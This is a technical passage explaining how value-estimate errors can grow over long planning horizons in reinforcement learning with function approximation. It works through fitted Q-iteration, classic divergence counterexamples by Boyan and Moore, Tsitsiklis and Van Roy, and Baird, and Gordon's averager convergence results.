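# Error Amplification over Long Planning Horizons in Reinforcement Learning

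## Background: how a value error travels backwards through a plan

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that deals with sequences of decisions. A program, called the agent, observes its situation, chooses an action, receives a numerical reward and moves to a new situation. The aim is to find a rule for choosing actions that collects as much reward as possible over time. Many methods evaluate a decision by estimating the reward that will follow, and they compute that estimate from estimates for later steps in the plan, so an error in a late estimate affects the estimates for every earlier step. Under some conditions, each step backwards also enlarges the error, so the error grows geometrically with the length of the plan. Wang, Foster and Kakade (2020), in *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?*, call this geometric error amplification.

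### States, policies and values

Navigation is the simplest example in *Reinforcement Learning*, the textbook draft by Agarwal, Jiang and colleagues (2022), and a corridor is enough to define the basic terms. A robot stands in a row of cells with a charging dock at the east end. Its state is the cell it occupies, and its two actions are a step east and a step west. Reaching the dock earns a reward of 1 and ends the task, and nothing else gives a reward. A policy is a rule that says which action to take in each state, such as "always go east".

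The value function V of a policy gives the expected total future reward from each state. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, usually makes distant rewards count for less, so the dock is worth γ^d to a robot d steps away. With γ = 0.95, the dock is worth 0.95 from one step away and about 0.36 from twenty. The function Q gives the expected total future reward for taking a particular first action in a state and then following the policy. If the robot is twenty steps from the dock and first moves west, it wastes two moves, so the Q-value of that action is 0.95^22, or about 0.32.

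The horizon H is the number of decisions in a plan. A discounted problem with discount factor γ has no last decision, so 1/(1−γ), usually called the effective horizon, is used in place of H. At γ = 0.95 the effective horizon is 20, which is also the total discounted value of a reward of 1 at every step forever.

### Backups, bootstrapping and fitted iteration

A Bellman backup computes a state's value from the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state: V(s) = r + γV(s′). If chance decides the next state, the backup averages over the possibilities. To find the best policy rather than evaluate a given one, it also takes the maximum over actions. In the corridor, backups fill in the cell beside the dock first, then its neighbour, and so on westwards. If the estimate beside the dock is 0.1 too high, the next cell's estimate is 0.095 too high, and nineteen cells further west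 the error has shrunk to about 0.04. With a separate table entry for each cell, backups pass errors on but never enlarge them.

A table is impossible when there are billions of states, so practical methods fit a function to examples, and each example needs a target value. One option is to run the policy and add up the rewards. *Approximate Planning*, a set of lecture notes, shows that stopping the run after T steps introduces a bias of at most γ^T/(1−γ), which shrinks as T grows. This target uses no value estimate, but computing it requires running the policy. Offline reinforcement learning, which means learning from a fixed dataset with no new interaction, rules that out. The recorded returns come from whatever policy collected the data. If that policy chose between two actions at random, a recorded run of 20 steps matches a given deterministic policy at every step with probability 1/2^20,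 about one in a million. Agarwal and colleagues describe an unbiased estimator that keeps only the matching runs, and the number of samples it requires includes this same exponential factor.

Bootstrapping avoids the waste. It trains a value estimate on a target that contains another value estimate, so a single recorded transition (state s, action a, reward r, next state s′) is useful whatever happened before or after it. Fitted Q-iteration, or FQI, is the standard offline method of this kind:

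1. Start with some function f₀, for instance zero everywhere.
2. For every recorded transition, compute the target y = r + γ·max f₀(s′, a′), with the maximum over the next action a′.
3. Fit a new function f₁ to these targets by least-squares regression, within a chosen class of functions.
4. Repeat with f₁ in place of f₀, and after K rounds choose in each state the action with the highest fitted value.

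To evaluate a fixed policy, one replaces the maximum over actions with the value of the action the policy would take. Fitted value iteration runs the same loop on V instead of Q, and needs a simulator that can try each action at a sampled state. In a problem with a fixed horizon, there is one regression per time step, from the last step back to the first. In the discounted version, each round corresponds to a time step, since after k rounds from a zero start the estimate accounts for k steps of reward. Practical algorithms also use this scheme. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) treats FQI and the deep Q-network, which uses a neural network as the fitted function, as special cases of one generic algorithm.

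### What the data and the function class must provide

Distribution shift is the difference between the distribution of the training data and the distribution of states and actions on which the estimates are used. Some shift is inherent in offline learning because, as Levine and colleagues point out, the purpose is to find a policy that does better than the recorded behaviour and therefore acts differently. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) still lists limited coverage and distribution mismatch as the fundamental difficulties of offline learning. Its own sharp results are mostly for tabular problems, which involve no regression across states.

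Two further conditions come from ordinary regression. Realizability assumes that the true value function lies in the class of functions being fitted. In the linear case, each state-action pair has a vector of d features, φ(s, a), and realizability requires that some weight vector θ gives Q(s, a) = θ·φ(s, a) for every pair. Feature coverage requires the data to vary in every direction of the feature space. It is measured by the smallest eigenvalue of the feature covariance matrix, which is the average of φφᵀ over the data. If that eigenvalue is zero, some direction never appears in the data, and more data of the same kind cannot determine the weight along it.

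Feature coverage requires the data to vary in every direction of the feature space. The data can meet this requirement and still omit most of the states that the policy visits, provided that the features of the omitted states are combinations of the features in the data.

### The error recursion

Write e_h for the size of the value error at step h of a plan. One backup and one fit connect it to the error at the following step:

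e_h ≤ c · e_{h+1} + ε

Here ε is the new error that the regression at step h adds, from noise or from a poor fit. The number c is the amplification factor, by which one step of backup and fitting can multiply an existing error. After the last decision there is nothing left to estimate, so the error there is zero, and unrolling the recursion gives

e_1 ≤ ε · (1 + c + c² + … + c^(H−1)).

The sum is H when c = 1 and (c^H − 1)/(c − 1) otherwise. The values below bound the error at the first step when ε = 0.01.

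| Amplification factor | H = 10 | H = 20 | H = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| c = 0.95 | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.17 |
| c = 1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| c = 1.2 | 0.26 | 1.9 | 73 |
| c = 2 | 10 | 10,500 | 11 billion |

If each step back through the plan multiplies the existing error by c and adds a new error ε, the total depends on whether c is below, at or above one. Below one, the error levels off at ε/(1−c) however long the plan, which is 0.2 for ε = 0.01 and c = 0.95. At exactly one, it grows in proportion to the horizon. Above one, it grows geometrically. With c = 2 and the same ε, the error bound after 20 steps is about 10,500, which is uninformative if each reward is at most 1, because no 20-step plan can then be worth more than 20. A smaller factor such as 1.2 gives an equally large bound over a somewhat longer plan.

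More data reduces ε slowly, because regression error typically falls in proportion to one over the square root of the sample size. Lowering the bound for c = 2 and H = 20 from 10,500 to 0.2, its value when c = 1, would require ε to shrink by a factor of about 52,000 and the dataset to grow by a factor of about 2.7 billion.

The recursion gives an upper bound on the error. Errors of opposite sign can cancel, and a large c may reflect a loose proof. Showing that amplification happens requires an explicit example in which the errors grow.

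Errors are amplified even in the benign cases. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives the standard bound for fitted methods, which multiplies the approximation error by 1/(1−γ)², or 400 at γ = 0.95. In the derivation by Agarwal and colleagues, one factor of 1/(1−γ) is the sum above with c = γ, and the other arises because the final policy acts on the flawed estimate at every step. The bound therefore grows polynomially with the effective horizon. It assumes Bellman completeness (a backup never leads out of the function class) and a bounded concentrability coefficient (the data contain whatever any policy visits, in sufficient proportion), which together keep c at γ.

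### Where a factor above one comes from

Each half of the procedure looks safe on its own. The backup is a non-expansion in the maximum norm, meaning that it never increases the largest difference between two functions across all states. Averaging over next states cannot produce a difference larger than the largest one already present, and neither can taking the best action under each function. Multiplying by γ then shrinks the difference if γ is below one, which makes the backup a contraction.

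Least-squares fitting picks the function in the class nearest to the targets under a different norm, the root of the average squared difference, with each state weighted by its share of the data. If the class is convex, the functions fitted to two sets of targets are no further apart in this norm than the targets themselves.

van der Laan and Kallus (2025), in *Fitted Q-Evaluation without Bellman Completeness via Occupancy Weighting*, trace the instability of fitted methods to this mismatch. The backup need not be a non-expansion in the data-weighted norm, the fit need not be one in the maximum norm, and the combination need not be one in either.

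In a two-state example, each state has one feature, which equals 1 in state A and 1.2 in state B. The policy moves from A to B and then stays in B. The true reward is zero everywhere, so the true value is also zero, and the linear estimate w × feature represents it exactly with w = 0. The plan has a fixed horizon and no discount, and all the data come from A. Suppose noise has left w at 0.1 at some step of the plan. The next round of backup and fitting then works as follows.

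| | Error at A | Error at B | Maximum norm | Data-weighted norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.100 | 0.120 | 0.120 | 0.100 |
| After the backup | 0.120 | 0.120 | 0.120 | 0.120 |
| After the fit | 0.120 | 0.144 | 0.144 | 0.120 |

The backup increases the data-weighted norm of the error because it carries an error from B, which has no weight in the data, to A, which has all of it. The fit then increases the maximum norm because the line through A extrapolates to B. Each operation leaves the other norm unchanged. Each round multiplies the error by 1.2, and with a new error of 0.01 in the same direction each time, w reaches 1.9 over 20 steps, as in the earlier table. Realizability holds in this example, and so does feature coverage, since the data contain the only feature. Bellman completeness fails because the backup of w × feature has the same value at A and B, and zero is the only function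 in the class with that property.

The factor depends on where the samples come from. If half of them come from B, least squares gives a factor of about 1.08. If all of them come from B, where the policy spends all its time after the first move, the factor is exactly 1.

When the data follow the long-run distribution of states under the policy itself, the next state has the same distribution as the current one. The average squared error is then the same at next states as at current states, so the backup does not amplify error in the norm that the regression uses. van der Laan and Kallus base a remedy on a version of this fact. They change only the regression weights, so that the data count in proportion to the policy's discounted frequency of visits to each state and action. With exact weights and a convex function class, the combined operation contracts again, by a factor of √γ in their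 default choice (about 0.975 at γ = 0.95). Such weights exist only if the data cover the states and actions that the policy visits, and in practice they must be estimated. Since changing the weights alone can restore the contraction, the norm mismatch is a real cause of its loss.

### Why one-step prediction has no such problem

Supervised learning is reinforcement learning with H = 1. Agarwal and colleagues spell out the correspondence for classification, where the input is the state, the predicted label is the action, and a correct prediction earns a reward of 1. The target in such a problem is an observation, so it contains no earlier estimate whose error a factor c could multiply.

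Distribution shift can still increase a supervised model's error, but only once. In the two-state example, a single regression on data from A with an error of 0.01 gives an error of 0.012 at B. More generally, Wang and colleagues note that under realizability and the strongest possible feature coverage, ordinary least squares recovers the d weights with a squared error of order d/n from n samples. If no feature vector is longer than 1, the prediction error at any input is at most the error in the weights, so the fit is good on every test distribution. In offline reinforcement learning, the same assumptions about realizability and coverage do not guarantee a good fit.

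Errors can also compound forwards in time, through the states a policy reaches. This is easy to confuse with the backward spread of value error, but it does not involve one value estimate feeding another. Levine and colleagues describe a policy trained by supervised learning to copy optimal actions, with an error rate of ε on the training states. One mistake can take it to states unlike any in its training data, where it may keep making mistakes until the end. Over a horizon of H steps, the best general bound on the expected number of mistakes is of order H²ε, compared with Hε if the training states come from the learned policy itself. For H = 20 and ε = 0.01, these are 4 and 0.2, ignoring an additive constant.

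### The classic treatments

Wang and colleagues cite several works on error amplification caused by distribution shift and a long horizon: Gordon (1995, 1996), Munos and Moore (1999), Ormoneit and Sen (2002), Kakade's thesis (2003), and Zanette and colleagues (2019). These works provide additional assumptions that limit this amplification. Wang and colleagues also cite Van Roy (1994) and Tsitsiklis and Van Roy (1996) for proofs that particular algorithms diverge.

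Researchers published examples of divergence in the mid-1990s, and Gordon responded by restricting the function class. Munos and Moore and their successors then worked on interpolation, Kakade on the mismatch of distributions, and Munos and Szepesvári on error bounds for fitted value iteration. In 2020, Wang, Foster and Kakade proved a lower bound showing that no algorithm can avoid error amplification if realizability and feature coverage are the only assumptions. Researchers later studied whether better data or more cautious algorithms would help, tested the effect with pre-trained features in 2021, and since 2025 have tried shortening the horizon.

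## Early divergence examples: Boyan and Moore, Tsitsiklis and Van Roy

In the early 1990s, Gerald Tesauro's backgammon program reached a world-class level by combining bootstrapping with a neural network. No comparable results appeared for other games, and Boyan and Moore (1995), in *Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, took this as a possible sign that the combination was unreliable. They tested fitted value iteration on problems small enough to solve almost exactly by other means, so they could check its estimates.

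### Fitted value iteration on three small tasks

Boyan and Moore use costs instead of rewards, so the value of a state is the lowest total cost of reaching a goal from it. In their simplest task, a gridworld, the state is a point (x, y) in a unit square. Each step moves 0.05 in one of four directions and costs 0.5, and the goal is the upper right-hand corner. The true value function, 20 − 10x − 10y, is linear. A harder version adds two oval puddles where steps have a higher cost. In the third task, a car with a weak engine must climb a hill, and if it is moving too slowly, it must first reverse up the opposite hill to gain speed. The total cost jumps at the speed below which the car has to reverse, so the true value function is discontinuous.

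Boyan and Moore combined value iteration with linear regression, quadratic regression, a neural network, and locally weighted regression, which fits a separate small regression around each query point and gives nearby examples the most weight. They called a run "good" if the fit matched the correct values at every round, and "lucky" if it did not but the run still ended with an optimal policy.

| Task | Linear | Quadratic | Locally weighted | Neural network |
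|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gridworld | lucky | diverged | good | lucky |
| Gridworld with puddles | not reported | not reported | diverged | diverged |
| Car on the hill | not reported | not reported | good | diverged |

Half of the eight reported combinations diverged. The quadratic run on the plain gridworld is the most surprising. Every linear function is also quadratic, with zero coefficients on the squared terms, so realizability holds even though Bellman completeness fails. After m rounds from a zero start, the correct intermediate function gives the cost of the cheapest m-step path. That cost is 0.5m wherever the goal is more than m steps away and falls to zero near the goal, so a quadratic cannot fit it, because a quadratic cannot be flat across most of the square and also bend down at one corner.

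The quadratic fitted to that shape underestimates the cost at the corner opposite the goal. The next backup uses a one-step lookahead from each sampled state, and near that corner a step away from the goal appears to lower the cost. The new targets there are therefore too low, and the next fit lowers the estimate there further. The underestimate grows with every round, and the final policy leads away from the goal.

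Quadratic regression diverged even though its fitting error, the ε in the error recursion, was always smaller than that of linear regression, which took more than 500 rounds but reached the optimum. The global shape of polynomials cannot fully explain the divergence, because locally weighted regression also reliably diverged on the puddle task, even though it can fit that task's true value function almost perfectly.

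### Grow-Support

Boyan and Moore saw two ways out. One was to restrict the function approximator, which Gordon did in the same year with averagers. The other was to change the algorithm, and they proposed one called Grow-Support. It assumes only that the approximator can represent the final value function, and it trains on a set of states, the support, whose costs it has already verified:

1. Put the goal states in the support with a cost of zero.
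2. Fit the approximator to the support alone.
3. For each sampled state outside the support, try every action. From the state that follows, simulate the greedy policy, which always takes the action with the lowest estimated total cost.
4. Accept an action if the simulation reaches the goal at a cost no higher than the fitted estimate plus a small tolerance. If any action passes, add the state to the support with the lowest total cost found.
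5. Repeat until the support stops growing.

These simulations are called rollouts. Each training target is the cost of a path that the simulation followed to the goal. A poor fit can still lead the simulation along a bad path, but the fitted value never enters a target, so the next round can't multiply its error.

On the gridworld with quadratic regression, the support grew from 4 states to 12 and then to all 256 in three rounds. With locally weighted regression on the puddle task, it included all but three states within five rounds, and the policy was optimal. With a neural network on the car task, the support excluded 50 states near the discontinuity, but the policy was optimal within the support. Boyan and Moore report near-optimal policies for every combination in their table, with no more computation than value iteration.

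Grow-Support requires a simulator, so it cannot work offline, and the published version also requires deterministic transitions. If chance affects the outcome, each check takes many rollouts.

### Sutton's reply

A year later, Sutton (1996), in a paper also titled *Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, reported good results on all three control tasks, though he added slight noise to the movements in the puddle task. He also solved a larger problem, the acrobot, in which a two-link robot must swing its lower end above a bar by applying force only at the middle joint.

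Sutton's algorithm, Sarsa, uses bootstrapping. It updates Q towards the immediate reward plus the Q-value of the action the agent actually takes next. For features, he used a CMAC, which covers the state space with several overlapping grids, each slightly offset from the others. A state falls in one tile of each grid, and its estimated value is the sum of the weights on those tiles. The puddle task used five grids of 5 × 5 tiles.

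Sutton named two main differences from the earlier experiments. First, Boyan and Moore had mostly used global approximators, in which fitting one region changes the estimates everywhere. Sutton used a CMAC, in which an update changes the estimates only for states that share a tile with the current one, so an error near the goal cannot directly lower the estimate at the opposite corner. Second, Boyan and Moore applied backups to a fixed sample of states, whereas Sutton's agent learned from on-policy data, meaning the states it encountered while following its current policy, apart from occasional random actions.

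Sutton changed both at once, so either difference could explain the success. Locally weighted regression is also local but diverged on the puddle task, which suggests that local features alone may not be enough.

Sutton also questioned the use of rollouts. Sarsa has a parameter λ that sets how much its targets rely on value estimates for later states. At λ = 0 the targets use the estimate one step ahead, and at λ = 1 they use only observed returns, as rollouts do. On four tasks, performance was best at intermediate values and worst at λ = 1. But he averaged performance over the first 40 trials for the puddle task and the first 20 for the car task, so these two results measure the speed of early learning more than the accuracy of the final estimate. The experiments also did not test Grow-Support, which uses rollouts to decide which states are ready for training.

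### The two-state example

Tsitsiklis and Van Roy had already constructed an example simple enough to solve by hand. They circulated it in a technical report in November 1994 and published it in *Feature-Based Methods for Large Scale Dynamic Programming* (1996). The example has two states and no choice of action. State 1 leads to state 2, and state 2 leads back to itself. All rewards are zero, so the true value of both states is zero. The approximator has a single weight w and estimates the value of state 1 as w and the value of state 2 as 2w. Setting w = 0 gives the true value function exactly.

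Both states lead to state 2, so a backup gives both the same target, γ · 2w. Suppose a share p of the data comes from state 2 and the rest from state 1. Least squares then chooses the new weight w′ that minimises

(1 − p)(w′ − 2γw)² + p(2w′ − 2γw)².

Setting the derivative with respect to w′ to zero gives

(1 − p)(w′ − 2γw) + 2p(2w′ − 2γw) = 0.

The terms in w′ add up to (1 + 3p)w′, and the others to 2γ(1 + p)w, so

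w′ = w · 2γ(1 + p)/(1 + 3p).

Since the true weight is zero, w is the error, and the fraction is the exact amplification factor. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy worked out the case of equal weighting, p = 0.5. The factor is then 6γ/5, so the error diverges whenever γ exceeds 5/6, which corresponds to an effective horizon of more than six steps. At γ = 0.99, an effective horizon of 100 steps, the factor depends on the data as follows.

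| Share of data from state 2 (p) | Amplification factor | Error after 50 rounds, from a start of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.98 | about 680 trillion |
| 0.25 | 1.414 | about 34 million |
| 0.5 | 1.188 | about 5,500 |
| 0.75 | 1.066 | about 25 |
| 0.9 | 1.017 | 2.3 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.61 |

The factor falls below one only if p exceeds (2γ − 1)/(3 − 2γ), which is about 0.96 here. Without discounting (γ = 1), the factor is above one for every p below 1.

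One round with equal data from each state shows why the weight grows. If w = 1, the estimates are 1 and 2, and the backup gives both states a target of 1.98. No single weight can match both targets, so least squares gives w′ = 1.188. The new estimates are 1.188 for state 1, well below its target, and 2.376 for state 2, well above it. The underestimate at state 1 has no further effect because no state leads there, but the overestimate at state 2 enters both targets in the next round.

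The diverging and converging rows of the table differ only in their data distribution. The divergence is not caused by a shortage of data or a poor choice of features. Realizability holds at every p, and so does feature coverage, since the average squared feature is 1 + 3p, which is always at least 1. With equal data, each state makes up half the dataset, so no policy can visit either state more than twice as often as it appears in the data.

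### Why on-policy data restore stability

If the data come from running the policy, state 2 dominates because the process never leaves it. A 26-step run that starts in state 1 has p = 25/26 (about 0.962), just enough for stability at γ = 0.99. Sutton pointed out to Tsitsiklis and Van Roy that on-policy sampling prevents the divergence, and they credit him with prompting their next paper.

In *An Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning with Function Approximation*, Tsitsiklis and Van Roy (1997) studied temporal-difference (TD) learning, which adjusts the weights after each observed transition to move the estimate a small step towards the bootstrapped target. They proved that TD with on-policy sampling converges for any linear approximator with linearly independent features, under technical conditions that every finite problem of the kind they study satisfies. The same argument covers a full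 backup followed by a fit.

The proof uses the property on which van der Laan and Kallus later based their reweighting. Let μ be the policy's long-run distribution of states, also called its stationary distribution, and let D be the difference between two value functions. After a backup, the difference at state s is γ times the average of D over the next states s′. With each state weighted by μ(s), the squared size of that average satisfies

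Σ μ(s) (E[D(s′) | s])² ≤ Σ μ(s) E[D(s′)² | s] = Σ μ(s′) D(s′)².

The inequality holds because the square of an average never exceeds the average of the squares, and the equality holds because μ is stationary. The backup is therefore a non-expansion in this norm, and the discount multiplies the difference by γ.

On-policy regression also weights the states by μ, so a linear fit is an orthogonal projection, which by Pythagoras' theorem cannot lengthen a vector. Both operations are therefore non-expansions in the same norm, and the amplification factor for a full round is at most γ.

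If the true value function is linear in the features, the on-policy estimate converges to it. Otherwise, when λ = 0, the final error is at most 1/(1 − γ) times that of the best linear fit, or 100 times at γ = 0.99. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy credit V. Papavassiliou with a sharper bound that reduces this multiplier to 1/√(1 − γ²), or about 7 at the same γ.

They also proved a converse. For any sampling distribution fixed without regard to the process, there is a process with zero rewards and a single feature on which TD diverges if the discount factor is close enough to one. A varied dataset therefore does not, in general, guarantee that TD is stable.

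The positive result assumes a linear approximator, and Tsitsiklis and Van Roy gave an example of on-policy divergence with a nonlinear one. It has three states, zero rewards, and a single parameter that moves the three estimated values along an outward spiral. A backup shrinks and rotates the vector of values, but the point on the spiral nearest to the result is further out than the starting point, so the error increases. They called the example somewhat contrived and left open whether neural networks could fail in the same way.

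The proof also assumes a fixed policy, whereas Sutton's agent changed its policy as its estimates changed. Gordon (2000) partly filled this gap in *Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation Converges to a Region*, proving that the weights in Sarsa with λ = 0 may oscillate forever but stay within a bounded region. This makes Sutton's success less surprising, although his plotted runs for the puddle and car tasks used λ = 0.9. *The divergence of reinforcement learning algorithms with value iteration and function approximation* presents a simple test problem on which many other algorithms diverge while following a greedy policy.

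### Baird's counterexample, the deadly triad and the limits of the examples

Baird's *Residual Algorithms* (1995) gives another well-known counterexample, again with zero rewards and linear features. It has more weights than states, and its features can represent any value function. A full least-squares fit would therefore match every target and converge as a table would, but TD diverges when it takes small steps equally often at every state.

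These failures share three ingredients, which Sutton and Barto later named the deadly triad: function approximation, bootstrapping and off-policy learning, which means learning about one policy from data generated by another. The lecture slides *Off-policy methods with approximation* give the rule that any two are safe but all three together may be unstable. The spiral example diverges on-policy, so the rule is reliable only for linear approximators. Van Hasselt et al. (2018) note in *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad* that several algorithms combine all three successfully, and they studied deep Q-networks to find out when the combination causes problems in practice.

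Each of these examples makes a particular algorithm fail. In the two-state problem, an update leaves the estimate w unchanged when w = c · w, where c is the amplification factor. Unless c is 1, the only solution is w = 0. An algorithm that solves this equation directly instead of iterating finds the true value function from the same data that make fitted value iteration diverge. A rollout from either state also returns zero. Diddigi, Kamanchi and Bhatnagar keep the incremental form of TD and add a penalty to its updates, which makes it converge on off-policy data with linear features. Ruling out every algorithm requires a family of problems that have different values but produce nearly indistinguishable data. Wang, Foster and Kakade used such a family to obtain their lower bound in 2020.

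## Gordon's averagers

Geoffrey Gordon, then at Carnegie Mellon University, restricted the function approximator instead of changing the algorithm as Boyan and Moore had. In *Stable Function Approximation in Dynamic Programming* (1995), he proved convergence for a wide class of approximators, including k-nearest-neighbour, which predicts the average of the k closest training examples. For this class, the amplification factor is at most γ, whatever the distribution of the training data.

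### The approximator as a mapping

Gordon treated the approximator as a mapping A that takes a list of targets, one for each sampled state, and returns a fitted value for every state. If the sampled states stay the same from round to round, so does A, and each round of fitted value iteration applies the Bellman backup T and then A.

Stability depends on whether A can enlarge the difference between two lists of targets. Suppose the lists differ by at most 0.1 at any sampled state. If the two fitted functions can differ by more than 0.1 somewhere, A is an expansion in the maximum norm. If they never can, whatever the targets, A is a non-expansion. A value error is such a difference, between the targets from a wrong estimate and those from the correct values. According to SciSpace, a service that summarises research papers, Gordon attributes divergence to "exaggeration", meaning that the more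 a method can exaggerate small changes in its targets, the more often it diverges.

### A line and an average through three points

For three sampled states at positions 0, 1 and 2 with targets 0, 1 and 1, the least-squares line has an intercept of 1/6 and a slope of 1/2.

| Position | Target | Straight line | Nearest neighbour | Average of all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.17 | 0 | 0.67 |
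| 1 | 1 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.17 | 1 | 0.67 |
| 3 | none | 1.67 | 1 | 0.67 |

At position 2 the line is above every target, even though there is a training example at that point. The prediction there is −1/6 of the first target plus 1/3 of the second plus 5/6 of the third. These weights sum to one, but the first is negative, so lowering the target at position 0 raises the prediction at position 2. If each target can change by up to 1, the prediction can change by up to 1/6 + 1/3 + 5/6 = 4/3.

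With suitable transitions, this overshoot makes value iteration diverge. Suppose the state at position 0 ends the task, the other two states both lead to position 2, and every reward is zero. If the estimate at position 2 is v, the targets are 0, γv and γv, and the fitted line gives a new estimate of (7/6)γv at position 2. The true value is 0, so the error grows whenever γ exceeds 6/7. At γ = 0.95, each round multiplies the error by about 1.11, and an initial error of 1 becomes 7.8 after 20 rounds. On the same problem, nearest neighbour multiplies the error by 0.95 per round, which reduces it to 0.36 after 20 rounds. Averaging all three targets multiplies it by 0.63 per round.

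### Why an averager cannot enlarge an error

An averager predicts a weighted average of its targets. For targets y₁, …, y_n, its prediction at state s is

(Ay)(s) = b(s) + Σ β_i(s) y_i,

where the weights β_i(s) are non-negative and sum to at most one. The weights and the constant b(s) may depend on the positions of the samples but not on the targets. The constant matters only if the weights sum to less than one, and it then pulls the prediction towards a default value.

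*CS287 Advanced Robotics Lecture 4 (Fall 2019) Function Approximation* (Abbeel, 2019) lists nearest neighbour and linear interpolation over triangles as examples of averagers. State aggregation, which gives every state in a group the same value, is another. Linear and polynomial regression are generally not averagers because some of their weights can be negative. The same is true of locally weighted regression when it fits a slope around each query point, which may be why it diverged on Boyan and Moore's puddle task.

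The proof that an averager is a non-expansion takes one line. For two lists of targets y and z, the constant cancels, and

|(Ay)(s) − (Az)(s)| ≤ Σ β_i(s) |y_i − z_i| ≤ max |y_i − z_i|.

The first inequality requires the weights to be non-negative, and the second requires them to sum to at most one. Since both inequalities hold at every state, the fitted functions are no further apart than the targets.

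The backup already shrinks differences by γ in the maximum norm. For any two value functions f and g, therefore,

‖ATf − ATg‖ ≤ ‖Tf − Tg‖ ≤ γ‖f − g‖.

The combination is a contraction, so by the contraction mapping theorem it has exactly one fixed point (a function that another round leaves unchanged), and the iteration converges to it from any starting function. At γ = 0.95, about 90 rounds reduce the distance to the fixed point by a factor of 100.

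The argument works because neither operation increases distances in the maximum norm. Unlike Tsitsiklis and Van Roy's later proof, it doesn't require on-policy data or a fixed policy, so it also covers backups that take the maximum over actions. Convergence requires neither Bellman completeness nor realizability. Non-expansion is sufficient for convergence but not necessary. In the three-state problem, the straight-line fit is an expansion, yet the iteration converges if γ is below 6/7.

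### The error bound

Convergence alone says little about accuracy, since the average of all targets also converges and usually makes a poor value function. Gordon therefore also bounded the error of the limit. Abbeel (2009), in the lecture slides *CS 287*, refers to Gordon's paper for the result and gives it in this form. Let V* be the true optimal value function, and let Ṽ be any function that the averager reproduces exactly when its own values are the targets. If Ṽ is within ε of V* at every state, the iteration converges to a function V̄ with

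‖V̄ − V*‖ ≤ 2ε/(1 − γ).

Here ε measures how well the averager can represent the true values, and the effective horizon multiplies it.

The 2 comes from the averager, which changes the true values V* by at most 2ε. The averager maps Ṽ to itself and cannot increase distances. Since Ṽ is within ε of V*, the averager's output for V* is within ε of Ṽ, and therefore within 2ε of V*. If the estimate has an error of e before a round, its error afterward is at most γe + 2ε. This is the error recursion with c = γ and a new error of 2ε per step, and it levels off at 2ε/(1 − γ).

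The bound still grows polynomially with the horizon. The multiplier on ε is 40 at γ = 0.95 and 200 at γ = 0.99, so an effective horizon five times as long makes the bound five times as large.

Acting greedily on the learned values adds a second factor of 1/(1 − γ). Abbeel shows that a greedy policy based on values with an error of e loses at most 2γe/(1 − γ) compared with the optimal policy. Combining the two bounds gives a loss of at most 4γε/(1 − γ)². With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.95, the value error is at most 0.4, but the bound on the loss is 15.2. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no policy is worth more than 20, so this guarantee rules out very little. Reducing the bound to 1 would require ε to be about 0.0007. That accuracy is hard to achieve at every state, though a geometric bound would require far greater accuracy.

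The same slides include a guarantee that does not require the approximator to be a non-expansion. If every fit is within ε of its targets at every state and in every round, the value error levels off at no more than ε/(1 − γ). Divergent methods fail this condition. In the three-state problem, the fitted line is off by one-sixth of the target at position 2, so the fitting error grows with the estimate and no fixed ε covers all rounds.

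### An exact algorithm for a different problem

Gordon's second idea was that an approximate algorithm for one environment is an exact algorithm for another. Suppose an action leads to a state s′ whose estimated value is 0.8 times the value at sample x₁ plus 0.2 times the value at sample x₂. The backup gives the same number as if the action led to x₁ with probability 0.8 and to x₂ with probability 0.2. Non-negative weights that sum to one can always serve as probabilities in this way. If they sum to less than one, the remaining probability leads to an end state with a fixed payoff.

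Fitted value iteration with an averager is thus ordinary value iteration on a derived decision problem whose only states are the samples and any such end states. This also explains its stability, because exact value iteration converges on any finite discounted problem. If no reward exceeds 1, no true value in the derived problem can exceed 1/(1 − γ). The line in the three-state problem cannot be interpreted this way, because −1/6 cannot be a probability.

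The corridor with the charging dock provides an example of the derived problem. Suppose the samples are the dock and the cells 5, 10, 15 and 20 steps from it. One averager estimates a cell's value by averaging the nearest sample on each side, weighted by closeness, and another copies the value of the nearest sample. With the dock worth 1 and γ = 0.95, exact calculation gives the following values.

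| Steps from the dock | True value | Weighted average of two samples | Nearest sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.774 | 0.792 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.599 | 0.627 | 0 |
| 15 | 0.463 | 0.496 | 0 |
| 20 | 0.358 | 0.393 | 0 |

With the weighted average, a step towards the dock moves the robot five cells with probability 0.2 and otherwise leaves it where it is. Its average speed is correct, but its arrival time is now random. Under discounting, a random arrival time is worth more than a certain one with the same average, so the estimates are slightly too high. Their largest error in the corridor is 0.037. Interpolating the true values gives an ε of 0.007, for which the bound permits an error of 0.28, so the bound is quite loose here.

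With the nearest-sample averager, the robot never moves. A single step from a sampled cell leads to a cell whose nearest sample is the one the robot has just left, so every sample except the dock has a value of zero in the derived problem. The iteration is stable but produces a useless answer. The bound correctly indicates this risk, because ε is about 0.08 or more, which permits an error above 3 when no state is worth more than 1. Averaging can also create routes that do not exist. If two neighbouring samples are on opposite sides of a wall, the derived problem may allow the robot to pass through it.

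Gordon's 1995 paper also contains experiments, from which he drew the modest conclusion that these methods "can be useful". The paper's proof is more important.

### Learning without a model

The 1995 analysis assumes a model of the environment, so the program can examine any transition in any order. Gordon called such problems "offline", a word that now has a different meaning. Gordon's *Stable Fitted Reinforcement Learning* (1996) covers agents that have no model and must learn by acting.

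An agent of this kind visits some state-action pairs more often than others, and so updates their values faster. Gordon represented this by giving each pair its own learning rate. Let b be the smallest rate, with all rates below one. Without function approximation, an update is still a contraction in the maximum norm, with a factor of 1 − b(1 − γ). Adding an averager preserves the contraction if the averager leaves any function it has already fitted unchanged, as state aggregation does. If the averager is also linear in its targets, the final error is at most

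‖c‖/(b(1 − γ)),

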